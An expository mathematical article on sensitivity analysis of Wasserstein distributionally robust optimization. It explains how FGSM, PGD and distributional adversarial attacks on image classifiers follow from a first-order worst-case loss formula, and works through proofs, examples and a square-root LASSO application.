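# Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and the gradient-based adversarial attacks derived from it

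## Adversarial perturbations, Wasserstein distance and robust optimization

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization is a method for choosing a model when the exact distribution of the data is unknown. It considers all distributions within a given distance of the observed one, measured by how much transport is needed to turn one into the other, and picks the model with the smallest expected loss under the worst of them. The method comes from operations research and is relevant to adversarial attacks on neural networks because the worst nearby distribution of images amounts to a collection of slightly altered images on which a network does badly. When the permitted distance is small, sensitivity analysis gives closed-form expressions for the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with distance and for the alterations that achieve this rate. Two standard attacks on image classifiers,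 the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), are the special case in which every image has the same limit on how much it can be altered.

### How a small change makes a classifier err

A classifier takes an input $x$, here usually an image written as a vector of pixel values, and returns a label. Its loss $J(x, y)$ measures how badly the output fits the true label $y$. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice or care, but enough that the classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, produced the best-known one by changing each pixel value of a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The network's answer changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with more than 99% (described in the web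 exposition *Wasserstein Distributional Robustness of Neural Networks*).

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to make a model vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, whereas earlier explanations had attributed this vulnerability to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of its $n$ inputs, and an attacker can change each input by at most $\delta$. The attacker increases the sum most by raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative weight, each by $\delta$. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum grows by $\delta m n$. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $n$ is 3,072, so with $m = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the sum grows by about 3.1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights have magnitude 0.1, such changes typically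 move the sum by $\delta m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.055. A classifier can therefore tolerate random noise but still misclassify an input after an adversarial change no larger than the noise. In line with this account, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of handwritten digits after an attack with $\delta = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, although people can still read such digits.

A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss is close to its tangent. Write $g = \nabla_x J(x, y)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (the model itself stays fixed). Then $J(x + v, y) \approx J(x, y) + \langle g, v \rangle$ for a small change $v$, and the argument about weights applies with $g$ in place of $w$. This gives the FGSM update of 2014:

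$$x' = x + \delta \, \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

It costs one gradient per image. The tangent is only trustworthy near $x$, though, and an attacker who can afford more computation will take several short steps and look at the gradient again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this multi-step attack, PGD, as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\delta\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\big),$$

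where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\delta$ brings the result back into the allowed set. When the rule is that no pixel may change by more than $\delta$, the projection simply clips each pixel to within $\delta$ of its original value. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

The iteration was older than their paper. What Mądry and colleagues added was a problem that both attacks try to solve:

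$$\min_\theta \; \mathbf{E}\Big[\max_{\|v\| \le \delta} J_\theta(x + v, y)\Big],$$

with $\theta$ for the parameters of the model. The inner maximum is the attacker's task and the outer minimum is the task of whoever trains the network. FGSM is a one-step attempt at the inner maximum, and PGD a more patient one.

### Input norm and dual norm

The rule "no pixel may change by more than $\delta$" is one way among several to limit the size of a change. The general tool is the $l_r$ norm, $\|v\|_r = (\sum_i |v_i|^r)^{1/r}$, which for $r = \infty$ becomes the largest $|v_i|$. The norm that limits how far an input may move is the input norm. Once it is fixed, the question is how much the linearized loss can rise for a move of unit length, and the answer defines a second norm, the dual norm of the gradient:

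$$\|g\|_s = \max\{\langle g, v \rangle : \|v\|_r \le 1\}, \qquad \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{s} = 1.$$

A move $v$ that attains this maximum is a steepest direction, written $h(g)$. With a budget of $\delta$, the maximum rise in the linearized loss is $\delta \|g\|_s$.

Take an "image" of two pixels with gradient $g = (3, -4)$. Its $l_\infty$ norm is 4, its $l_2$ norm 5 and its $l_1$ norm 7. Which of these matters to the attacker depends on the input norm:

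| Input norm, limiting the move | Dual norm of $g$ | Steepest direction $h(g)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ | $l_1$: 3 + 4 = 7 | (1, −1) |
| $l_2$ | $l_2$: √(9 + 16) = 5 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| $l_1$ | $l_\infty$: 4 | (0, −1) |

The first row is FGSM. Under an $l_\infty$ limit, every pixel may change by the full amount at once, so the attacker changes all of them and the pixel gradients add up. Under $l_2$, the attacker moves the image along the gradient, and under $l_1$, the attacker puts the whole perturbation into the most sensitive pixel.

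A star usually marks the dual norm, but the original papers put it on different norms, though the mathematics is the same. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, put it on the norm that measures moves, while Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, put it on the norm that measures gradients.

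### Wasserstein distance, the ball and the min-max problem

A whole data set, rather than a single image, can be treated as a probability distribution $P$ over pairs of image and label. For $n$ test images, $P$ puts mass $1/n$ on each pair. An attack turns $P$ into another distribution $Q$, and the Wasserstein distance measures how far apart the two are. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) compare the two distributions to piles of sand in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. A transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much sand goes from each place in the first pile to each place in the second, and the distance is the minimum transport cost over all plans.

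The cost of moving one unit has to reflect what an attacker may do. Bai and colleagues use

$$d\big((x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2)\big) = \|x_1 - x_2\|_r + \infty \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y_1 \ne y_2\}.$$

Changing the picture costs as much as the input norm of the change. Changing the label costs infinitely much, so no plan of finite cost does it: the attacker may doctor a photograph of a cat but cannot make it truly a photograph of a dog. With this cost, and with $\pi$ running over all couplings of $P$ and $Q$, the distance of order $p$ is

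$$W_p(P, Q) = \inf_\pi \big(\mathbf{E}_\pi[d^p]\big)^{1/p} \quad (1 \le p < \infty), \qquad W_\infty(P, Q) = \inf_\pi \, \operatorname{ess\,sup}_\pi d.$$

The essential supremum is the largest distance that any mass travels, ignoring trips of probability zero. At $p = 1$, $W_p$ is the average distance traveled. Larger values of $p$ give long trips more weight, and at $p = \infty$ only the longest trip matters, however little mass makes it. Kuhn and colleagues also show that $W_p(P, Q)$ never decreases as $p$ increases.

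The Wasserstein ball $B_\delta(P)$ is the set of all distributions within distance $\delta$ of $P$, and the robust training problem is

$$\inf_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in B_\delta(P)} \mathbf{E}_Q[J_\theta(x, y)].$$

Problems of this min-max form go back to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a newsvendor should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known. They are a compromise between ordinary stochastic optimization, which assumes a single distribution is correct, and classical robust optimization, which uses no probabilities and optimizes for the worst outcome in a given range. Planning for that worst outcome can make decisions too cautious.

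An attacker cannot change the trained model, so only the inner maximization remains, which gives the worst-case loss $V(\delta) = \sup_{Q \in B_\delta(P)} \mathbf{E}_Q[J(x, y)]$. Bai and colleagues cannot compute this loss exactly for an expressive neural network, so they use its slope at $\delta = 0$, the sensitivity $\Upsilon$, which is a power mean of the dual norms of the loss gradients.

### Pointwise and distributional attackers

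The attacks of 2014 and 2017 belong to the pointwise threat model, in which every image may move by at most $\delta$ and no image's allowance depends on any other's. This is exactly the case $p = \infty$. As Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, put it, $W_\infty(P, Q) \le \delta$ holds if and only if some plan turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any mass further than $\delta$. Hence

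$$\sup_{W_\infty(P, Q) \le \delta} \mathbf{E}_Q[J(x, y)] = \mathbf{E}_P\Big[\sup_{\|x' - x\| \le \delta} J(x', y)\Big].$$

Moving every image to the worst point within $\delta$ of it produces a distribution in the ball, so the left side is at least as large as the right. Conversely, any distribution in the ball comes with a transport plan that moves each image by at most $\delta$. No image's loss after the move can exceed the largest loss within $\delta$ of its starting point, so the left side is at most as large as the right.

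The identity requires a measurability condition, because a supremum over uncountably many points can give a function with no well-defined expectation. Pydi and Jog prove the identity for a class of losses that includes every Borel-measurable one, and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it separately for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. The usual training losses of neural networks are continuous, and the plain error count takes two values, so these conditions cover any loss an experimenter would use.

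For finite $p$, the distributional attacker has more freedom than the pointwise attacker. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that for every $p$ the worst-case loss over the Wasserstein ball is at least the pointwise worst case with the same $\delta$. This holds because if each image moves by at most $\delta$, the average of the $p$-th powers of the distances moved is at most $\delta^p$, so the $W_p$ ball contains every distribution the pointwise attacker can produce.

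What the distributional attacker can do besides is shift budget between images. For $n$ images that move by distances $m_1, \dots, m_n$, the constraint becomes

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n m_i^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \delta.$$

This description is nearly exact for a finite data set. The exact worst case may have to split one image's mass between two altered versions, but Staib and Jegelka show that an attacker who doesn't split gives up at most $LD/n$ in loss, where $L$ limits how steeply the loss can change, $D$ is the largest distance any single image moves, and $n$ is the number of images. This loss is negligible with thousands of images.

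Two images are enough to see the difference. Suppose the data set is one cat and one dog, and $\delta = 5$ in some convenient unit. Since the labels differ, no finite-cost plan can swap them, and the cheapest plan takes each image to its own altered copy. The attacker can spend evenly and move both by 5, or unevenly and move the cat by 1 and the dog by 7:

| Moves (cat, dog) | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_3$ | $W_\infty$ |
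|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 7) | 4 | 5 | 5.56 | 7 |

At $p = 2$ both attacks use the same budget, because (1 + 49)/2 = 25. At $p = 3$ and at $p = \infty$ the uneven one exceeds the budget. Suppose the network mislabels the cat after a move of 1 in the worst direction, and the dog only after a move of 7. A pointwise attacker with budget 5 fools the network on the cat, where 4 units are wasted, but fails on the dog, so half of the images are still classified correctly. The $W_2$ attacker can move the cat by 1 and the dog by 7, which fools the network on both. Bai and colleagues explain the strength of distributional attacks in the same way: images near the decision boundary need only small perturbations, which leaves more of the budget for images far from it.

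Suppose the loss rises by 1 per unit of movement on the cat and by 7 per unit on the dog. Moving both images by 5 adds (5 + 35)/2 = 20 to the average loss, while moving the cat by 1 and the dog by 7 adds (1 + 49)/2 = 25. But if the loss rises by 1 per unit on both, the equal moves add 5 and the unequal moves only 4, and no other division of the budget beats 5. Bai and colleagues call the distributional threat model strictly stronger than the pointwise one for finite $p$. It does permit a strictly larger range of attacks, but the damage need not be strictly greater. When the loss rises in proportion to the move, as in this example, unequal moves do more damage only if the loss rises faster on some images than on others. An error count jumps instead of rising steadily, so unequal moves can do more damage even when the images are equally vulnerable. If the cat and the dog both need a move of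 6, a pointwise budget of 5 fools the network on neither, while the $W_2$ attacker can leave one alone and fool the network on the other by moving it $5\sqrt{2} \approx 7.07$. Staib and Jegelka claim only "at least as strong" in their theorem. Real images do differ in how vulnerable they are, and experiments are needed to measure by how much.

Attacks with equal $\delta$ can also differ in how visible their changes are. With $n$ images and $p = 2$, an attacker who changes only one image can move it by $\delta\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each and an $l_2$ budget of 1/2, that is 50, while the greatest possible distance between two such images is only about 55. The attacker could replace one photograph with almost any other. This is a poor use of the budget because it would spoil only one image in 10,000, but the model permits it, so a drop in accuracy under a $W_2$ attack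 should not be read as a drop under imperceptible changes. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) also use the distributional model for defence, fine-tuning existing networks against it in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*.

### Why transport is the right measure for perturbed data

Much of the work on robust optimization uses other measures of distance between distributions, most often the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same point. The divergence of a distribution $Q$ from $P$ is infinite if $Q$ puts mass where $P$ has none. As Bartl and colleagues point out, if $P$ consists of $N$ observed points, every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball around it is supported on those same $N$ points. If the points are images, an adversary confined to such a ball can make the difficult ones more frequent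 but cannot alter their pixels. Wasserstein balls around the same $P$ contain both discrete and continuous distributions, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn observed in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015), so they include distributions over images that are not in the data.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, use a photograph to demonstrate a second defect of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They describe each picture by its histogram of grey levels from 0 to 255. A poor camera has recorded a low-contrast version of a true scene, and a third picture is so dark that little can be made out. Measured from the recorded histogram, the divergence is 5.05 for the true picture and only 2.33 for the dark one, so any divergence ball large enough to include the true picture also includes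 the dark one. The Wasserstein distances of order 1 are 30.7 for the true picture and 84.0 for the dark one, so a ball with a radius between these values includes only the true picture. The divergence fails here because it does not account for how close grey levels are to each other, for example that 100 is nearer to 101 than to 250.

Some relatives of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, such as Burg entropy, do allow mass to move to new points. But with Burg entropy the amount that can move does not depend on the distance, so it models small perturbations no better than the Kullback-Leibler divergence does. The Wasserstein distance is harder to handle analytically, however, as Bartl and colleagues acknowledge.

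### Wasserstein attacks within a single image

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, belong to a separate line of work that solves a different problem. They treat a single image as a distribution of brightness over pixel positions, and the distance between two images measures how much brightness must move between pixels and how far. In their six-pixel example, sliding the pattern one pixel to the right is a small change in this distance but a maximal one in the $l_\infty$ norm. Making every pixel slightly greyer is a small change in $l_\infty$ but a large one in Wasserstein distance, because brightness has to travel halfway across the image.

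In the attack of Wong and colleagues, the Wasserstein distance replaces the input norm. The threat model is still pointwise, because each image has its own fixed budget that cannot be transferred to another image. Wong and colleagues themselves distinguish this from earlier work on distributional robustness, which perturbs the underlying data distribution. The radii are not comparable either. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, their attack cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1, which corresponds to moving a tenth of an image's brightness by one pixel. In a Wasserstein ball around the data distribution, a budget of $\delta = 0.1$ instead limits how far whole images move in the chosen input norm, on average over the data set.

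## The first-order formula for the worst-case loss and its proof

For a trained model with loss $J$ and input gradient $g = \nabla_x J(x, y)$, Bartl and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss over a small Wasserstein ball rises with the radius along a straight line, up to an error that vanishes faster than the radius:

$$V(\delta) = V(0) + \delta\,\Upsilon + o(\delta), \qquad \Upsilon = \big(\mathbf{E}_P \|g\|_s^q\big)^{1/q}.$$

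Here $V(0)$ is the ordinary expected loss, $\|g\|_s$ is the dual norm of the gradient, and $q$ is the conjugate exponent of $p$, so that $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The term $o(\delta)$ is an error whose ratio to $\delta$ goes to zero as $\delta$ does. The formula replaces a maximization over infinitely many distributions with an average that requires one gradient per input, taken at the unaltered data.

Bai and colleagues restate the theorem for neural networks and add the attack that achieves this slope, which Bartl and colleagues had used inside their proof. It moves each input to

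$$x' = x + \delta \, h(g) \left(\frac{\|g\|_s}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1}.$$

The steepest direction $h(g)$ has length 1 in the input norm, so the last factor determines how the attacker divides the budget. An input moves further than $\delta$ if its gradient is larger than $\Upsilon$, and less if it is smaller. When $p = 2$, the exponent $q - 1$ is 1, so the distance is proportional to the size of the gradient. As $p$ grows, the exponent falls towards 0 and the distances become equal.

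Take again the data set of one cat and one dog, where the loss rises by 1 per unit of movement on the cat and by 7 on the dog, and the budget is 5. Since the loss is linear here, the formula has no error term:

| $p$ | $q$ | $\Upsilon$ | Cat's move | Dog's move | Added loss $\delta\Upsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.57 | 2.34 | 6.19 | 22.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 25 |
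| 1.5 | 3 | 5.56 | 0.16 | 7.92 | 27.8 |

The division into 1 and 7 is therefore the best one at $p = 2$, and not merely better than equal moves.

The loss enters $\Upsilon$ only through its gradients, which is peculiar to transport. For a Kullback-Leibler ball whose radius is measured as the square root of the divergence, Bartl and colleagues quote a result of Henry Lam that the slope is the square root of twice the variance of the loss. A Kullback-Leibler adversary can only reweight the existing images, so it gains nothing if the network has the same loss on all of them, however steep the loss is around each. If the data consist of a single image, this adversary can do nothing, while the Wasserstein slope is $\|g\|_s$ at that image.

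### The upper bound

Let $X$ be an input drawn from $P$. We omit the label from the notation because no attack with finite transport cost changes it. Every distribution in the ball is the distribution of $X + Z$ for some random perturbation $Z$ with $\mathbf{E}\|Z\|_r^p \le \delta^p$. The perturbation may depend on both $X$ and independent randomness, so an attack can split the mass at one input among several points.

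The first half of the proof shows that no such attack achieves a slope above $\Upsilon$. Between $X$ and $X + Z$ the loss changes by the integral of its gradient along the way:

$$J(X + Z) - J(X) = \int_0^1 \big\langle \nabla_x J(X + tZ), \, Z \big\rangle \, dt.$$

By the definition of the dual norm, the inner product is at most $\|\nabla_x J(X + tZ)\|_s \, \|Z\|_r$. Its expectation is the mean of a product, to which Hölder's inequality applies: $\mathbf{E}[AB] \le (\mathbf{E}A^q)^{1/q} (\mathbf{E}B^p)^{1/p}$ for nonnegative $A$ and $B$. (For $p = 2$ this is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.) With $B = \|Z\|_r$ the second factor is at most $\delta$, and hence

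$$\frac{V(\delta) - V(0)}{\delta} \le \sup_Z \int_0^1 \Big(\mathbf{E}\big\|\nabla_x J(X + tZ)\big\|_s^q\Big)^{1/q} dt.$$

The right side would equal $\Upsilon$ if the gradient were evaluated at $X$ instead of at the partly moved input $X + tZ$. The remaining step is to let $\delta$ go to zero. The moves then shrink to zero in $p$-th power mean, and because the gradient is continuous, its values at $X + tZ$ approach $g$.

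Continuity alone does not make the expectations converge, since the perturbation may move a few inputs far away, to points where the loss is very steep. Bartl and colleagues exclude this with a growth condition, which bounds the gradient at $x$ by a constant times $1 + |x|^{p-1}$. Since $q(p-1) = p$, the $q$-th power of the gradient then grows no faster than $|x|^p$, and the Wasserstein ball of order $p$ controls such $p$-th powers. Without a condition of this kind, the worst-case loss can be infinite at every positive radius. This happens when $p = 2$, $J(x) = x^4$ and all data are at 0. Moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass by $\delta/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ stays within the Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ and adds $\varepsilon \cdot \delta^4/\varepsilon^2 = \delta^4/\varepsilon$ to the expected loss, which grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Pixel values lie in a bounded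 range, so for images the growth condition holds whenever the gradient is continuous over that range.

### The lower bound and the worst-case perturbation

The second half of the proof exhibits an attack with slope $\Upsilon$. If $\Upsilon = 0$ there is nothing to prove, because $V(\delta)$ is never below $V(0)$. Otherwise set $Z = \delta T$ with

$$T = h(g) \left(\frac{\|g\|_s}{\Upsilon}\right)^{q-1}.$$

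This attack spends exactly the budget. Multiplying $1/p + 1/q = 1$ by $pq$ gives $q + p = pq$, that is, $p(q-1) = q$. Since $h(g)$ has length 1,

$$\mathbf{E}\|T\|_r^p = \frac{\mathbf{E}\|g\|_s^{p(q-1)}}{\Upsilon^{p(q-1)}} = \frac{\mathbf{E}\|g\|_s^q}{\Upsilon^q} = 1,$$

and so $\mathbf{E}\|Z\|_r^p = \delta^p$. The gain in the linearized loss, per unit of $\delta$, is

$$\mathbf{E}\langle g, T\rangle = \frac{\mathbf{E}\big[\|g\|_s \, \|g\|_s^{q-1}\big]}{\Upsilon^{q-1}} = \frac{\Upsilon^q}{\Upsilon^{q-1}} = \Upsilon.$$

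The true gain is the same expression with the gradient taken at $X + t\delta T$ and averaged over $t$ from 0 to 1. As $\delta$ shrinks, these points converge to $X$, and the growth condition again justifies taking the limit inside the expectation. The slope of $V$ at 0 is therefore at least $\Upsilon$. Together with the upper bound, this proves the theorem.

One can derive $T$ instead of guessing it. Lengthening one input's move $m$ slightly adds loss in proportion to $\|g\|_s$ and uses budget in proportion to $m^{p-1}$, the derivative of $m^p$ up to a constant. The best division of the budget makes the ratio of added loss to budget used the same for every input, since otherwise the attacker could increase the loss by shifting budget from one input to another. So $m^{p-1}$ is proportional to $\|g\|_s$, and $m$ is proportional to $\|g\|_s^{1/(p-1)} = \|g\|_s^{q-1}$.

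The attack deterministically moves each input to a single point, whereas the exact worst case may have to split an input's mass. Bartl and colleagues note that the form of the exact worst-case distribution is unknown apart from some degenerate cases. They consider it a key insight of their work that simply shifting inputs along the gradient is still good enough to first order.

The same method covers attackers who must keep certain averages over the data unchanged. Bartl and colleagues needed this for option prices, where the mean of the future stock price is fixed. For $p = 2$ and one-dimensional data, if the attacker may not change the mean of the data, the slope is the standard deviation of the gradient instead of its root mean square. If the cat and the dog were two numbers on a line, with gradients 1 and 7, the slope would fall from 5 to 3, because the attacker would have to move the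 cat down by as much as the dog moves up, which would slightly reduce the loss on the cat.

### Re-optimizing the model

So far the model has stayed fixed while the data moved. Bartl and colleagues proved their theorem for the full min-max problem, in which whoever trains the model may choose new parameters for each radius. Write $V_\theta(\delta)$ for the worst-case loss of the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\Upsilon_\theta$ for its sensitivity. Then

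$$\inf_\theta V_\theta(\delta) = \inf_\theta V_\theta(0) + \delta \inf_{\theta^*} \Upsilon_{\theta^*} + o(\delta),$$

where $\theta^*$ runs over the parameters that minimize the ordinary expected loss. The slope is the same as if the trainer could choose only among the ordinary minimizers. Adapting the model to the attack brings no gain of first order.

This is an instance of the envelope theorem from economics, and a one-parameter example shows why it holds. Suppose that near the optimum the ordinary loss is $\frac{c}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^2$ above its minimum, and that $\Upsilon_\theta$ changes at rate $b$ as $\theta$ moves. Shifting the parameter by $\eta$ from $\theta^*$ changes the worst-case loss by about $\frac{c}{2}\eta^2 + \delta b \eta$. The best shift, $\eta = -\delta b/c$, is of order $\delta$, but it lowers the loss by only $\delta^2 b^2/(2c)$, which is of order $\delta^2$.

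Robust training may still reduce the worst-case loss substantially at a radius where $\delta^2$ terms matter. It can also help when many models fit the data equally well, as is often the case with large networks, because the infimum over $\theta^*$ selects the least sensitive of them, and ordinary training may not find that one.

The shift in the parameters has its own formula. With $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the ordinary expected loss in $\theta$ at $\theta^*$, the optimal parameters at radius $\delta$ are

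$$\theta_\delta = \theta^* - \delta \, H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \Upsilon + o(\delta), \qquad \nabla_\theta \Upsilon = \Upsilon^{1-q} \, \mathbf{E}_P\Big[\|g\|_s^{q-1} \, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta J \; h(g)\Big].$$

This is the one-parameter calculation with $c$ and $b$ replaced by their counterparts in many dimensions. It is not a valid proof, because $V_\theta(\delta)$ need not be differentiable in $\theta$, even for a very smooth loss. Bartl and colleagues give the counterexample $J = \theta x + \theta^2$ with all data at $x = 0$, for which $V_\theta(\delta) = \delta|\theta| + \theta^2$ has a kink at its minimum. Their proof uses Lagrange multipliers instead. It requires the loss to be twice continuously differentiable, $H$ to be invertible, and the gradient $g$ to be nonzero almost everywhere (or else its derivative in $\theta$ to be zero).

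The condition that $H$ be invertible is a serious obstacle for neural networks. In a network with ReLU units, which output $\max(t, 0)$ for an input $t$, one can multiply the weights going into a unit by any positive constant and divide those coming out by the same constant without changing any prediction. The minimizers therefore form continuous families along which the loss is constant, so $H$ has no inverse.

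Linear regression does satisfy the conditions, and there the formula explains how a well-known estimator behaves. Let the loss be the squared error $(y - \langle x, a\rangle)^2$ with coefficients $a$, let $p = 2$, and let the attacker change $x$ but not $y$. For this problem Jose Blanchet and co-authors had already found the worst-case loss at every radius:

$$V_a(\delta) = \Big(\sqrt{V_a(0)} + \delta\|a\|_s\Big)^2 = V_a(0) + 2\delta \|a\|_s \sqrt{V_a(0)} + \delta^2\|a\|_s^2.$$

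The gradient of the loss is $-2(y - \langle x, a\rangle)\,a$. The root mean square of its dual norm is $2\|a\|_s\sqrt{V_a(0)}$, which matches the middle term. The error of the linear approximation is exactly $\delta^2\|a\|_s^2$. If the attacker's input norm is $l_\infty$, then $s = 1$, and minimizing $V_a(\delta)$ is the same as minimizing the root mean squared error plus $\delta$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. This is the square-root LASSO, a regression method that pulls coefficients towards zero.

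No closed form exists for its solution in general. The sensitivity formula supplies one for small $\delta$. With $a^*$ for the least-squares coefficients and $D = \mathbf{E}[xx^{\mathsf T}]$,

$$a_\delta \approx a^* - \delta \sqrt{V(0)} \, D^{-1} \mathrm{sign}(a^*).$$

For an $l_2$ attacker, $a^*/\|a^*\|_2$ replaces the sign vector. Bartl and colleagues compared the approximation with the exact LASSO solution and found a close fit. They used 2,000 simulated observations with ten independent standard normal inputs, standard normal noise and coefficients from −3 to 1.5. In that simulation $D$ is nearly the identity and $V(0)$ is nearly 1, so every coefficient moves towards zero by about $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.1$, the coefficient −3 becomes roughly −2.9 and the coefficient 0.2 becomes 0.1. Under an $l_2$ attacker, all ten coefficients shrink by the same percentage, 2.3%.

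The simulation also suggests that the approximation stops being valid once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.2, because the formula then changes the sign of the smallest coefficient, which the LASSO does not do.

### Which conditions the theorem needs

Bartl and colleagues assume that $p$ lies strictly between 1 and infinity, that the norm is strictly convex, and that the loss has a continuous gradient. FGSM uses $p = \infty$ and the $l_\infty$ norm, so it violates the first two assumptions. Bai and colleagues also state the formula for $p = \infty$.

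Strict convexity means that the unit ball has no flat faces, so the steepest direction is unique and changes continuously with the gradient. The $l_\infty$ ball is a cube, so it does have flat faces. Where one component of the gradient is zero, the attacker can move the corresponding pixel either way or not at all, and the sign vector jumps as that component crosses zero. This doesn't affect the value of $\Upsilon$, because the lower bound only requires some direction of unit length to achieve the dual norm, and the sign vector does. But the formula for the parameters depends on which direction the attacker picks, so the square-root LASSO result requires that no component of $a^*$ be zero.

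The theorem allows the inputs to be restricted to a closed convex set, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1, but only if the boundary of that set has probability zero. A photograph lies on the boundary if any of its pixel values is exactly 0 or 1. If the loss would rise with the brightness of a pixel that is already at 1, an attacker who must respect the range cannot use that part of the gradient, but $\Upsilon$ still includes it. The upper bound in the proof still holds, so for such images $\Upsilon$ is an upper bound on the true slope and may be larger than it.

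The differentiability assumption matters most for neural networks. Bai and colleagues drop it and assume only that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance moved. As stated, this assumption is too weak. Let $J(x) = |x|$, which is Lipschitz with $L = 1$, and put all the data at its kink, $x = 0$. The attacker can raise the loss by $\delta$ by moving every point a distance $\delta$, and no attack does better, by Hölder's inequality. So $V(\delta) = \delta$ and the slope is 1. But the formula uses the derivative at 0, which does not exist. Software usually sets this derivative to 0, which would make the sensitivity 0. Always using the largest slope magnitude next to the kink doesn't work either. It would give a sensitivity of 1 for $J(x) = -|x|$, although no attack can raise that loss.

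It is enough, however, to add that the loss has a gradient at almost every data point. The gradient need not be continuous. Let $\omega_x(t)$ be the largest amount, per unit of distance, by which the loss can exceed its tangent at $x$ within distance $t$. Where the gradient exists, $\omega_x(t)$ goes to zero with $t$, and it is never more than $2L$. For any attack,

$$J(X + Z) - J(X) \le \|Z\|_r \big(\|g\|_s + \omega_X(\|Z\|_r)\big),$$

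and Hölder's inequality turns this into

$$\frac{V(\delta) - V(0)}{\delta} \le \Upsilon + \sup_Z \Big(\mathbf{E}\,\omega_X(\|Z\|_r)^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

When $\delta$ is small, most inputs barely move, and for them $\omega$ is close to zero. The few that move far contribute at most $(2L)^q$ times their probability, which also goes to zero. So the slope is at most $\Upsilon$. The earlier proof of the lower bound still holds, since the gain per unit of $\delta$ never exceeds $L\|T\|_r$. The argument works for every $p > 1$, including $p = \infty$.

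ReLU networks require this version because a ReLU unit has a kink where its input $t$ is zero, which gives the network's loss kinks along many surfaces in the space of images. A Lipschitz function has a gradient except on a set of volume zero, so images drawn from a distribution with a density would miss the kinks with probability 1. Bartl and colleagues treat a case of this kind, for the $l_2$ norm and a gradient that is continuous outside a set of volume zero. Their example, from finance, is the average loss of a portfolio in its worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. This average involves $\max(t, 0)$, the function that a ReLU unit computes, and its sensitivity is the length of the vector of holdings divided by $\alpha^{1/p}$.

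A test set of 10,000 photographs has no density, though, because all its mass is on 10,000 points. The formula still holds if none of these points lies exactly on a kink. With trained weights, it is unlikely but possible that one does. For example, a unit without a bias term whose only inputs come from a completely black patch receives a total input of exactly zero.

### Why p = 1 behaves differently

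The formula fails at $p = 1$, where the conjugate exponent is infinite and $\Upsilon$ would be the largest gradient norm at any data point. Bartl and colleagues give the counterexample $J(x) = x^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1, with all data at 0. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the formula would give a slope of 0. But an attacker can move a fraction $\delta$ of the mass from 0 to 1, an average transport distance of $\delta$, which raises the expected loss by $\delta$. So $V(\delta) = \delta$, and the slope is 1.

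For larger $p$ the same trick costs too much. Moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the mass by a distance $D$ uses up the budget when $\varepsilon D^p = \delta^p$, so the attacker can move a fraction $(\delta/D)^p$. If the loss is Lipschitz, the gain is at most

$$\Big(\frac{\delta}{D}\Big)^p L D = L \, D^{1-p} \, \delta^p.$$

For any $p > 1$, the gain from moving mass a fixed distance $D$ vanishes faster than $\delta$, so long moves do not affect the first-order formula. At $p = 1$ the gain is $L\delta$ whatever the distance, so long moves gain as much per unit of budget as short ones. The last step of the proof's upper bound then fails, because the $q$-th power mean is replaced by a maximum when $q$ is infinite. A small amount of mass reaching a steep region barely changes the power mean, but the maximum counts the slope there in full, however little mass reaches it.

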